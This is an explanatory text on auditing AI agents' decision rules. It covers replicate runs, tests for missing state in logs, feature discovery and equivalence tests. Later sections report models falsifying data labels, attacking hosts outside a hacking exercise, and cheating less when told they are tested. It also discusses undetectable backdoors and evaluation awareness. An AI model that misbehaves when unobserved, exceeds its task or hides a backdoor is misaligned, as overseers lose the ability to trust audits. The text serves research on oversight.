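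The same runs measure how much the unrecorded differences matter. Let D be the share of tickets on which the two runs disagree. For a single ticket, the probability of disagreement is 2π(1 − π), so D/2 estimates the average of π(1 − π), the part of the cell's variance that is due to the agent's own randomness. By the law of total variance, the rest comes from differences between tickets:

variance of π = p̄(1 − p̄) − D/2 = 0.25 − 0.095/2 = 0.2025,

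where p̄ is the cell's escalation rate. This is the same 81% of the total as before, but the auditor has now found it without knowing what the missing inputs are.

Weaker influences take more runs to detect. If the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, unnamed inputs would account for 4% of the variance and the runs would agree 52% of the time. The auditor would need 2,500 tickets for 52% to be two standard errors above 50%.

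When an action is rare, rerunning only the tickets on which the agent took that action is more efficient. Suppose the agent escalates 20 of 1,000 tickets. If it chose them at random, two full sets of runs would still agree on 96% of tickets, because both would close nearly all of them. If the auditor reruns just those 20, an agent with a fixed rule will escalate all of them again, while one that escalates each ticket with probability 0.02 will probably escalate none.

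In the participation task described earlier, Ezaki and colleagues found that repeated answers agreed in 78% to 92% of cases for the four model settings that followed the threshold rule. Independent choices made at the same rates would agree in about 50% of cases.

The auditor must use the deployed agent's sampling settings. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most probable token. An agent that normally escalates a ticket with probability 0.6 might then escalate it in every run, and the auditor would mistake a random choice for a fixed rule. The provider must also generate a new answer for each run, because a stored answer will be the same every time even if the agent's policy is random. If the agent writes explanations, identical wording in every run suggests stored answers or a temperature of zero.

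### What replicates miss

Replicates reveal only the effects of inputs that vary among the sampled tickets. The company's instructions may determine every decision, but if they are the same on every ticket, they contribute nothing to the variance. Similarly, if an agent closed every ticket written in French, an auditor whose tickets were all in English would not detect this.

A hidden variable that changes between runs looks like randomness. This happened when the company drew a new confidential instruction for each run, and it would also happen if the provider sent each request to one of two model versions at random.

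The 81% could also be the combined effect of many small differences in wording rather than a single feature. The auditor can narrow down the source before naming a feature. Suppose each ticket consists of a customer's message and an account record. The auditor makes pairs of tickets that share a message but have records drawn at random from other tickets in the cell, and other pairs that share a record but not a message. If only the message matters, the agent's decisions will agree in 90.5% of the pairs that share a message and 50% of the pairs that share a record. The auditor can then divide the message into parts and repeat the procedure. However, some of the combined tickets will contain contradictions, and the agent may react to those.

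### Testing logs for missing state

An auditor who has only logs can check whether the agent's earlier decisions help predict its current one. They would not help if the recorded features of the current ticket included everything the agent responds to. With the two confidential instructions described earlier, the agent escalates 82% of tickets that follow an escalation and 18% of those that follow a closed ticket, even though all the tickets look alike. Something must therefore be missing from the record, as the rank of the table also showed by ruling out a single type.

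When the auditor records many features, few situations repeat exactly, so rates can't simply be compared. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) develops a test for such data, which checks whether the recorded states and actions form a first-order Markov process.

The test for the Markov property uses two models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from them to the previous state and action. If the Markov property holds, whatever the first model can't predict about the future is unrelated to whatever the second can't recover about the past, so the product of their errors averages zero. This is true even if only one of the models is accurate, which makes the test less sensitive to poor predictions. A single comparison could miss some kinds of dependence, so the test repeats it for 100 random transformations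 of the data and several gaps in time, then uses the largest result.

The test concerns how situations change, and it assumes that actions depend only on the current state. An auditor of an agent usually wants to test that assumption, and can adapt the test to do so by predicting the current action instead of the next state. In the example with two instructions, an escalation counts as 1 and a closed ticket as 0. The best prediction of either the current or the previous decision is 0.5, so every error is 0.5 or −0.5. The product of the two errors is 0.25 when the decisions match and −0.25 when they differ. Its average is 0.82 × 0.25 − 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.16, but it would be zero if actions depended only on the current state. Shi and colleagues' proof of how often the test gives false alarms covers only the original version, so the auditor would have to check this for the adapted one.

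They applied the original test to eight weeks of hourly records from six people with diabetes. The state consisted of blood glucose, food and exercise, and the action was the dose of insulin. When the state covered one, two or three hours, the test rejected the Markov property, with p-values of 0, 0 and 0.001. With four hours the p-value was 0.068, above their threshold of 0.01, so they stopped. With a threshold of 0.1, they would have added a fifth hour.

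Adding past observations to the state doesn't always make up for a missing feature. In a simulated game, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and a player who listens hears it behind the correct door 70% of the time. Each sound adds information about the tiger's location, so no fixed number of recent sounds is enough to predict the next one as well as possible. At a 10% significance threshold, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the simulations in almost every setting, even with ten past observations in the state. Adding the tiger's true location to the state reduced rejections to about the rate expected by chance.

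A rejection shows that the recorded state is incomplete but does not identify the cause. Shi and colleagues conclude that there is a hidden state if the test still rejects after they add many past steps. But the counting agent described earlier, which has no hidden variable and an unlimited memory, could produce the same result. An update to the model could too. If the provider replaced a model that escalates 90% of tickets with one that escalates 10% halfway through the log, the auditor would again find escalation rates of 82% after an escalation and 18% after a closed ticket.

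Important features may be missing even if the test doesn't reject. Whether one ticket mentions a lawyer is probably unrelated to whether the previous one did. Earlier decisions would then not help predict the current one, and the log would pass, even though mentions of a lawyer account for 81% of the variance. Tests of this kind can detect only features that are related to the recorded past, while replicates can detect any feature that varies between tickets.

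### Finding features that no one had listed

Researchers can't rerun a judge on the same case. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) instead uses machine learning to find missing features in judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial, using cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina.

They first trained a neural network to predict these decisions from the pixels of defendants' mug shots. It scored 0.625 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Adding the charge, criminal record, age and gender raised the score to 0.780. The photograph alone provided 45% of the predictive signal above chance (0.125 / 0.280), or 27% on another common measure. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for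 violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

Known features explained little of this result. The researchers considered age, gender, race, skin tone, other people's guesses about whom a judge would jail, and four traits from psychological research, such as how trustworthy a face looks. Together, these explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. Controlling for them weakened the relationship between the predictions and the judges' decisions by only about a tenth.

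So something else in the photographs predicted the decisions, but an auditor could not tell from the network what it was. Comparing real photographs is a poor way to find out, because any two faces differ in many ways. If photographs have 1,000 yes-or-no features, each present half the time, two randomly chosen photographs will differ in about 500 of them, even if only one affects the decision.

Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore trained a second network to generate realistic faces, and gradually altered each face to raise or lower its predicted chance of detention. In one pair, the predictions were 13% and 41%. They showed 50 pairs to each of 54 people recruited online, who guessed which face had the higher prediction and then learned the answer. Accuracy started near chance and reached 67%, compared with 51% for people who looked at real photographs. Nearly 40% of participants said the faces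 differed in how well-groomed they looked. The researchers relied on outside participants to avoid reading their own ideas into the images.

To find another feature, they retrained the first network on pairs of jailed and released defendants who were equally well-groomed, then repeated the procedure. About 22% of comments now described how heavy or full the face was. Other people then rated real photographs for both features. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 percentage points less often than the thinnest-faced.

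These features also seem to have been new to people who work in the courts. When the researchers asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, no one mentioned anything about defendants' appearance except race. After looking at pairs of photographs, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

The two new features and all the known ones still explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest may be prediction error, but the researchers can't tell how much because they don't know how consistently a judge would decide the same case. An auditor of an AI agent can use replicates to measure the agent's consistency. In the high-amount cell, a perfect predictor would explain 81% of the variance, so an auditor whose model explains 50% knows there is more to find. The auditor may also have everything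 the agent read, whereas the judges heard statements in court that were not in the researchers' data.

### Searching the recorded columns

Economists who build dynamic choice models have developed ways to learn from data which distinctions between states matter. In *A Recursive Partitioning Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Modeling in High Dimensional Settings*, Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan (2022) start with a long list of recorded variables. Recursive partitioning splits the data in two at the value of one variable that best separates different patterns of behaviour, then splits each part again. They prove that their version converges to a partition in which states in the same cell have similar choice and transition probabilities. The time it needs grows at most linearly with the number of variables, while the time to solve a standard model grows exponentially.

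The result can depend on how the algorithm chooses its splits. For the agent that escalates high-amount tickets from businesses and low-amount tickets from private customers, splitting by amount or customer type alone may not improve predictions of its choices. An algorithm that looks only for immediate improvement could therefore miss the agent's rule.

Geng, Nassif and Manzanares (2023), in *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, group states by the estimated values of the actions instead. The distance between two states is the largest difference in value for any action, and a standard clustering algorithm groups states that are close together. In the two-state engine example, keeping the engine is worth 6.619 at low mileage and 5.435 at high mileage, while replacing it is worth 5.503 at both, so the distance is 1.184. Red and blue buses with the same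 mileage would have a distance of zero, so the algorithm could merge them without anyone assuming that colour is irrelevant. The researcher still chooses the number of groups, and the values depend on a model in which the agent maximises payoffs. An auditor who doubts that model could instead group tickets by their estimated escalation probabilities.

Both methods can show that a neglected column matters, but only if that column is already in the data. Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge that their algorithm does not directly capture the effect of unobserved variables. If the database has no field for whether a ticket mentions a lawyer, these methods can at best find recorded fields that are related to it.

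### Proposing features from text

If the company kept the full text of its tickets, the auditor can search that too. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal activity from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Many of these patterns respond to a recognisable theme, such as legal threats. The auditor can run the tickets through any open language model, so this doesn't require access to the agent's internals.

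*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses such dictionaries to turn text into a long list of concepts, then applies statistical tests designed for many hypotheses at once. Training the autoencoder on a separate collection of text generates the hypotheses, so the list of concepts exists before anyone looks at the data under study. *Position* (2025) also recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts.

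Language models can also propose features directly, as Karvonen and colleagues' investigating model did. For the support agent, the auditor could run each ticket ten times and give a language model two piles: tickets the agent usually escalates and tickets it usually closes. If the agent's probability of escalating a ticket is either 0.95 or 0.05, fewer than one ticket in 10,000 would end up in the wrong pile. The model might well notice that the piles differ in whether the tickets mention a lawyer.

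### Why these methods don't escape the vocabulary problem

Each of these methods searches a longer list of features than the auditor's, but the list is still limited. Recursive partitioning can use only recorded columns, and a sparse autoencoder can use only the patterns in its dictionary. Ludwig and Mullainathan's procedure starts from raw pixels, but it can reveal only features that the face generator can vary and that people can put into words. Ludwig and Mullainathan say it cannot produce entirely new concepts that people do not yet understand. A language model that proposes features might suggest tone or urgency, but it would be less likely to suggest that an identifier's value falls below 1% of its maximum.

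The longer list may also be partly arbitrary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". Two auditors could therefore follow the same procedure and get different vocabularies.

Even a strong candidate may be only a proxy for the feature the agent uses. Suppose 90% of the tickets that mention a lawyer are formal in tone, compared with 10% of the others. The agent will escalate 86% of formal tickets and 14% of informal ones, even if it ignores tone. A search that included tone but not mentions of lawyers would find a difference of 72 percentage points.

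Repeated runs on the same ticket can reveal this mistake. If tone were the only feature that mattered, two runs on the same formal ticket would agree with probability 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76. They would actually agree 90.5% of the time, so the formal tickets must differ in some other feature that matters. But if the formal tickets were exactly the ones that mentioned a lawyer, this check would not reveal the mistake.

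Testing a long list of features also produces false discoveries. If an auditor tests 10,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5% level, about 500 will seem to matter. One remedy is to divide the 5% by 10,000, which raises the threshold for each feature from about 2 standard errors to about 4.6. This keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5% but may hide real effects.

The auditor can instead search for candidates in one set of tickets and test the best few in another. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases and left them untouched until a journal had accepted their paper. They had tried many models while writing it, so some of their results might have fitted only the data they had been using. Their main findings held up in the cases they had set aside. Ezaki and colleagues used new requests to test both the threshold rule and their suspected second rule for GPT-6 Sol. Only the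 threshold rule held up, and the model selected 41 of the 48 requests that fitted that rule.

### Confirming a candidate

New data can confirm that a feature predicts the agent's choices, but only an experiment can show that changing the feature changes those choices. Ludwig and Mullainathan could not experiment on judges, so they asked other people to make hypothetical decisions about defendants. The researchers randomly altered how well-groomed or heavy-faced the defendants looked in their mug shots. Participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced, so these features can influence decisions, but it is uncertain whether they influence real judges.

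An auditor can experiment on the agent itself. To separate the effect of mentioning a lawyer from the effect of tone, the auditor could take 50 new tickets from the high-amount cell and write four versions of each: formal and informal, each with and without a mention of a lawyer. If only the mention matters, the agent will escalate about 95% of the versions that include it and 5% of the others, whatever their tone. The difference in escalation rate between any two versions will have a standard error of about four percentage points.

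The edit may still change more than the auditor intends. Adding "my lawyer will contact you" also adds a threat and makes the ticket longer. The auditor could therefore try several wordings, including a neutral mention of a lawyer, such as a customer who works as one, and a threat that involves no lawyer. If the agent escalates the threat but not the neutral mention, "threatens the company" is a better name for the feature than "mentions a lawyer".

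The auditor can check whether another feature is missing by running each version twice. If the agent escalates 95% of the tickets that mention a lawyer and the exceptions are random, two runs on the same ticket will agree 90.5% of the time. If they always agree, some other feature determines the exceptions, and the auditor can look for it by comparing those tickets with the rest.

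## Can behaviour show that an agent ignores a variable?

A company may want to assure a regulator that its support agent ignores a feature such as the customer's age. An auditor can prove that the policy depends on age by finding one pair of histories that differ only in age and give different action probabilities. To prove that the agent ignores age, the auditor would have to show that no such pair exists, and even a short ticket has more possible wordings than anyone could test.

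### What 1,000 unchanged decisions show

Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 of last year's tickets at random and runs the agent on each one twice, with the customer's age set to 30 and then to 70. The decision never changes. If age changed the decision on a share p of last year's tickets, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 0.3%. In general, n trials without a change give a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n.

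Counting changes in both directions keeps opposite effects from cancelling out in an average. But the calculation works only if the agent always treats the same ticket the same way. If the agent randomises, the auditor has to compare how often the agent's decision changes with how often identical runs disagree, as Xu and colleagues did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, the model falsified none in 20,000 runs, which puts an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification. Even without the explanation, a test of only 100 runs would have had an 84%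 chance of missing the behaviour, which occurred in 0.17% of runs.

Such a bound applies only to the conditions that the auditor sampled. If the agent considers age only on tickets written in French, and one ticket in 1,000 is in French, a random sample of 1,000 tickets has a 37% chance of containing none in French. To bound the rate of change at 1% for French tickets, the auditor needs about 300 of them. Random sampling would take about 300,000 tickets to find that many. The auditor could instead write 300 French tickets, but would first have to suspect that the language matters.

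OpenAI reports that in difficult hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra never attacked either of two services that testers had planted outside the assigned target. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked at least one of them in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI cautions that GPT-6 Astra's result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings.

### Equivalence tests

If an agent randomises, an auditor usually compares escalation rates. Suppose the auditor assigns an age of 30 to a random half of 400 tickets and 70 to the rest, and finds escalation rates of 50% and 51%. The standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the data are compatible with an effect of ten points, so they provide little evidence about whether the agent ignores age.

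An equivalence test determines whether the effect is smaller than a stated size, called the margin. The null hypothesis is that the effect is at least that large, and the data must provide enough evidence to reject it. In practice, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. This is equivalent to running two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. The table shows the results for a margin of three points and an observed difference of one point.

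| Tickets at each age | 90% interval for the difference | Is the effect below three points? | Is there a significant effect (5% level)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −7.2 to 9.2 | not shown | no |
| 5,000 | −0.6 to 2.6 | yes | no |
| 20,000 | 0.2 to 1.8 | yes | yes |

In the last row, the auditor can conclude that the agent responds to age and the average effect is below three points. The hotel audit by Baig and colleagues supports a similar upper bound for management responses.

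The auditor should choose the margin before seeing the data, based on the smallest effect that would matter. Halving the margin requires about four times as many tickets, and no finite sample is large enough for a margin of zero.

### Dependence that no efficient test can find

An auditor who searches cleverly for rare conditions, instead of sampling at random, can still miss them. A malicious developer can plant a backdoor, a hidden dependence that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret pattern. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can be done to any classifier so that no test based on inputs and outputs will detect the backdoor with a feasible amount of computing. The proof assumes, as digital signatures do, that certain calculations are infeasible for anyone without a secret key.

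For some training methods, the result holds even if the auditor can inspect the model's weights and training data.

A clean behavioural audit therefore can't prove that a model has no hidden dependence if its developer had the skill and motive to conceal one. The company would need other evidence, such as reliable records of who trained the model and how. The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training produces dependences this well hidden. Ezaki and colleagues found that models were using identifiers, a dependence nobody had tried to conceal. If someone uses a backdoor, the logs may contain the input that triggered it, and an auditor who notices that input can rerun it with and without the suspected pattern.

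### Whether the agent takes itself to be under test

An agent may behave differently when it believes it is being tested, and this belief, which researchers call evaluation awareness, threatens the conclusions of almost any audit. An audit is a test, so the belief may hardly vary during it, just as account type hardly varied among the high-amount tickets in the first log.

Let e be the share of audit runs that the agent takes for tests. Let m₁ be its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and m₀ its rate in the others. The auditor observes only the overall rate,

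e m₁ + (1 − e) m₀.

In deployment, the agent presumably takes few situations to be tests, so the company mainly needs to know m₀. Suppose 1,000 audit runs contain no misbehaviour. The overall rate is then below 0.3%, so m₀ is below 0.3% / (1 − e). This bound is 0.6% if the agent takes half the runs to be tests, and 6% if it takes 95% of them to be tests. If it takes all of them to be tests, the audit puts no limit on m₀. The calculation assumes that the runs the agent doesn't recognise as tests resemble its real work.

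The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because an agent that thinks its environment is simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it seemed to have internet access. According to the system card, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The model often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not yet determine how much this influenced the model's actions.

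An auditor can't set evaluation awareness directly and can only add or remove cues, such as a sentence stating that the task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added such a sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

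The effect of the cue is not the same as the effect of the awareness. Suppose the line makes Fable 5.2 take every run for a test and has no other influence. The model's cheating rate when it takes itself to be under test is then 7%. If it took no runs for tests without the line, its rate when unaware is 34%. But if it already took half of them for tests, the rate x when unaware must satisfy

0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × x = 34%,

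so x is 61%. Without knowing how often the model suspected a test to begin with, one can conclude only that x is at least 34%. The line may also work in another way, for example by making the model pay more attention to the rules.

### How often models show evaluation awareness

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). In 2026, Apollo found a rate of 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast, and higher rates for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also measured both models on simulated versions of its employees' coding tasks.

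Anthropic used a different measure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored whether the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

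| Model | Setting | Evidence of awareness | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo's tests | written reasoning | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | Apollo's tests | written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Apollo's tests | written reasoning | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | simulated coding tasks | written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | simulated coding tasks | written reasoning | 9.6% |
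| Several models | the original coding tasks | written reasoning | 0.76% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audits | internal activity | 43% |

These figures are hard to compare because they depend on the tests as well as the model. Apollo found a rate of 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5 in one set of tests and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 in another. Apollo also concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because the model's evaluation awareness was so high and there was little time for testing.

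A model can also be aware that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. A drop in such mentions may therefore mean only that the model has stopped writing down what it recognises.

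Li and colleagues asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In separate research, the UK AI Security Institute found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models, but two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, could tell tests from deployment when asked. These results show that models could condition on whether they are being tested, but not that they do so unprompted.

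There is less evidence on that second question. cheema points out that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of evaluation awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

### Comparing audits with deployment

Deployment data contain the situations that audits lack, so an auditor can check whether the agent behaves differently in deployment than in audits. But misbehaviour rates could differ because the tasks differ. Audits often include unusually tempting situations, while a deployed agent may spend most of its time on routine work. The rates could also be equal by coincidence, if the agent behaves better under test but the tests are more tempting. In deployment, the auditor may also have to rely on a monitor that misses some misbehaviour.

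OpenAI made its test tasks closer to real use by starting from 54,218 real coding tasks. For each one, the model wrote a new final turn to the original conversation, while another model simulated the responses of its tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 34 of GPT-6 Astra's, a reduction of 53%. The reduction was about 57% when the researchers excluded tasks where either model had said it might be being tested. Expressed evaluation awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but the models could still have recognised tests without saying so, and that could explain it.

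The simulation was also imperfect. When a judge model compared a real and a simulated trajectory for the same task, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time. The rate would have been 50% if the two were indistinguishable.

Another difficulty arises when the real transcripts come from other models. In Li and colleagues' experiment, every judge model rated deployment transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. All the transcripts came from real use, yet the model that wrote them accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. Having the judge model rewrite up to nine of the last messages did not remove this effect. Li and colleagues recommend using deployment transcripts from the same model family as the model under study. OpenAI's simulation may face the same problem, because it preserved earlier conversations partly written by other models.

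### Claims that an auditor can support

An auditor can show that an agent ignores a variable if the claim is limited to a stated range of inputs. Suppose a loan agent reads only a form with 20 income bands, 10 loan sizes and 50 postcodes, which makes 10,000 possible forms. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same form, the auditor can test every possibility by running each form once. If changing only the postcode never changes the decision, the auditor has proved that this version of the agent ignores postcode on this form. The proof doesn't extend to a new version of the agent or a form with a comment box.

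When the range is too large to test completely, an auditor can test some values and assume that the agent's behaviour changes smoothly between them. Suppose that, with the rest of a ticket fixed, the escalation probability changes by at most 0.01 per $100 of the amount at any age. The effect of age is a difference between two such probabilities, so it changes by at most 0.02 per $100. If the auditor tests every multiple of $100 up to $10,000 and bounds the effect at 0.03 each time, the effect is at most 0.04 at every amount in that range, because no amount is more than $50 from a tested one.

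An auditor who has only logs may need such an assumption even to show that the agent does respond to age. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, studied tests of whether two variables are related once a third is held fixed. They proved that if all three are continuous and a test keeps false alarms below 5% for every possible distribution of the data, it can't detect any real relationship more than 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) notes that later work reached a similar conclusion for data that are not purely continuous.

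Testing this is difficult when the third variable is continuous, because its exact value never repeats. If the variable is the customer's account balance, any two tickets differ in it at least slightly, and that difference could explain why the agent treated them differently. The balance's distant decimal places might happen to track the customer's age. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) calls this a "blind spot", because age has no effect of its own but the test can't distinguish the data from data in which it does. An auditor can avoid this problem by assigning ages at random.

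For logs, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a solution that assumes the distribution of one variable changes gradually with the third. In the support example, customers with similar balances would have similar ages on average. The auditor can then shuffle ages among tickets with similar balances and check whether the agent's decisions are more closely related to the real ages than to the shuffled ones. In *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020), Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman divide the third variable into bins and, under several smoothness assumptions, work out how strong a relationship must be before any test can reliably detect it.

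Even without assuming smoothness, an auditor can make some bounded claims by accepting a guarantee that holds only as the data grow without limit. In *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, Sutherland (2026) proves that every test with such a guarantee on false alarms will almost entirely miss some relationships. But Sutherland also constructs a test with this guarantee that, given unlimited data, detects every relationship stronger than a threshold the auditor chooses.

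Smoothness is an assumption about the agent or its inputs, and it can be wrong. An auditor who assumed smoothness could have missed that GPT-6 Sol's behaviour changed abruptly when the value of a request's identifier crossed a threshold.

Assuming that the agent's rule is simple can reduce the work even more. Suppose tickets have 20 yes-or-no features besides age, which makes more than a million combinations. The auditor assumes that the agent's decisions are deterministic and that, if age matters at all, it matters whenever a certain two of those features have certain values. There are 190 pairs of features, each with four combinations of values, which gives 760 possible conditions. If the auditor sets the features by coin toss and tries both ages each time, a given condition holds in a quarter of the trials. After 34 trials, the probability of having missed any of the 760 is below 5%. But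 if age mattered only when ten features had particular values, the auditor would miss the effect in 34 trials about 97% of the time.
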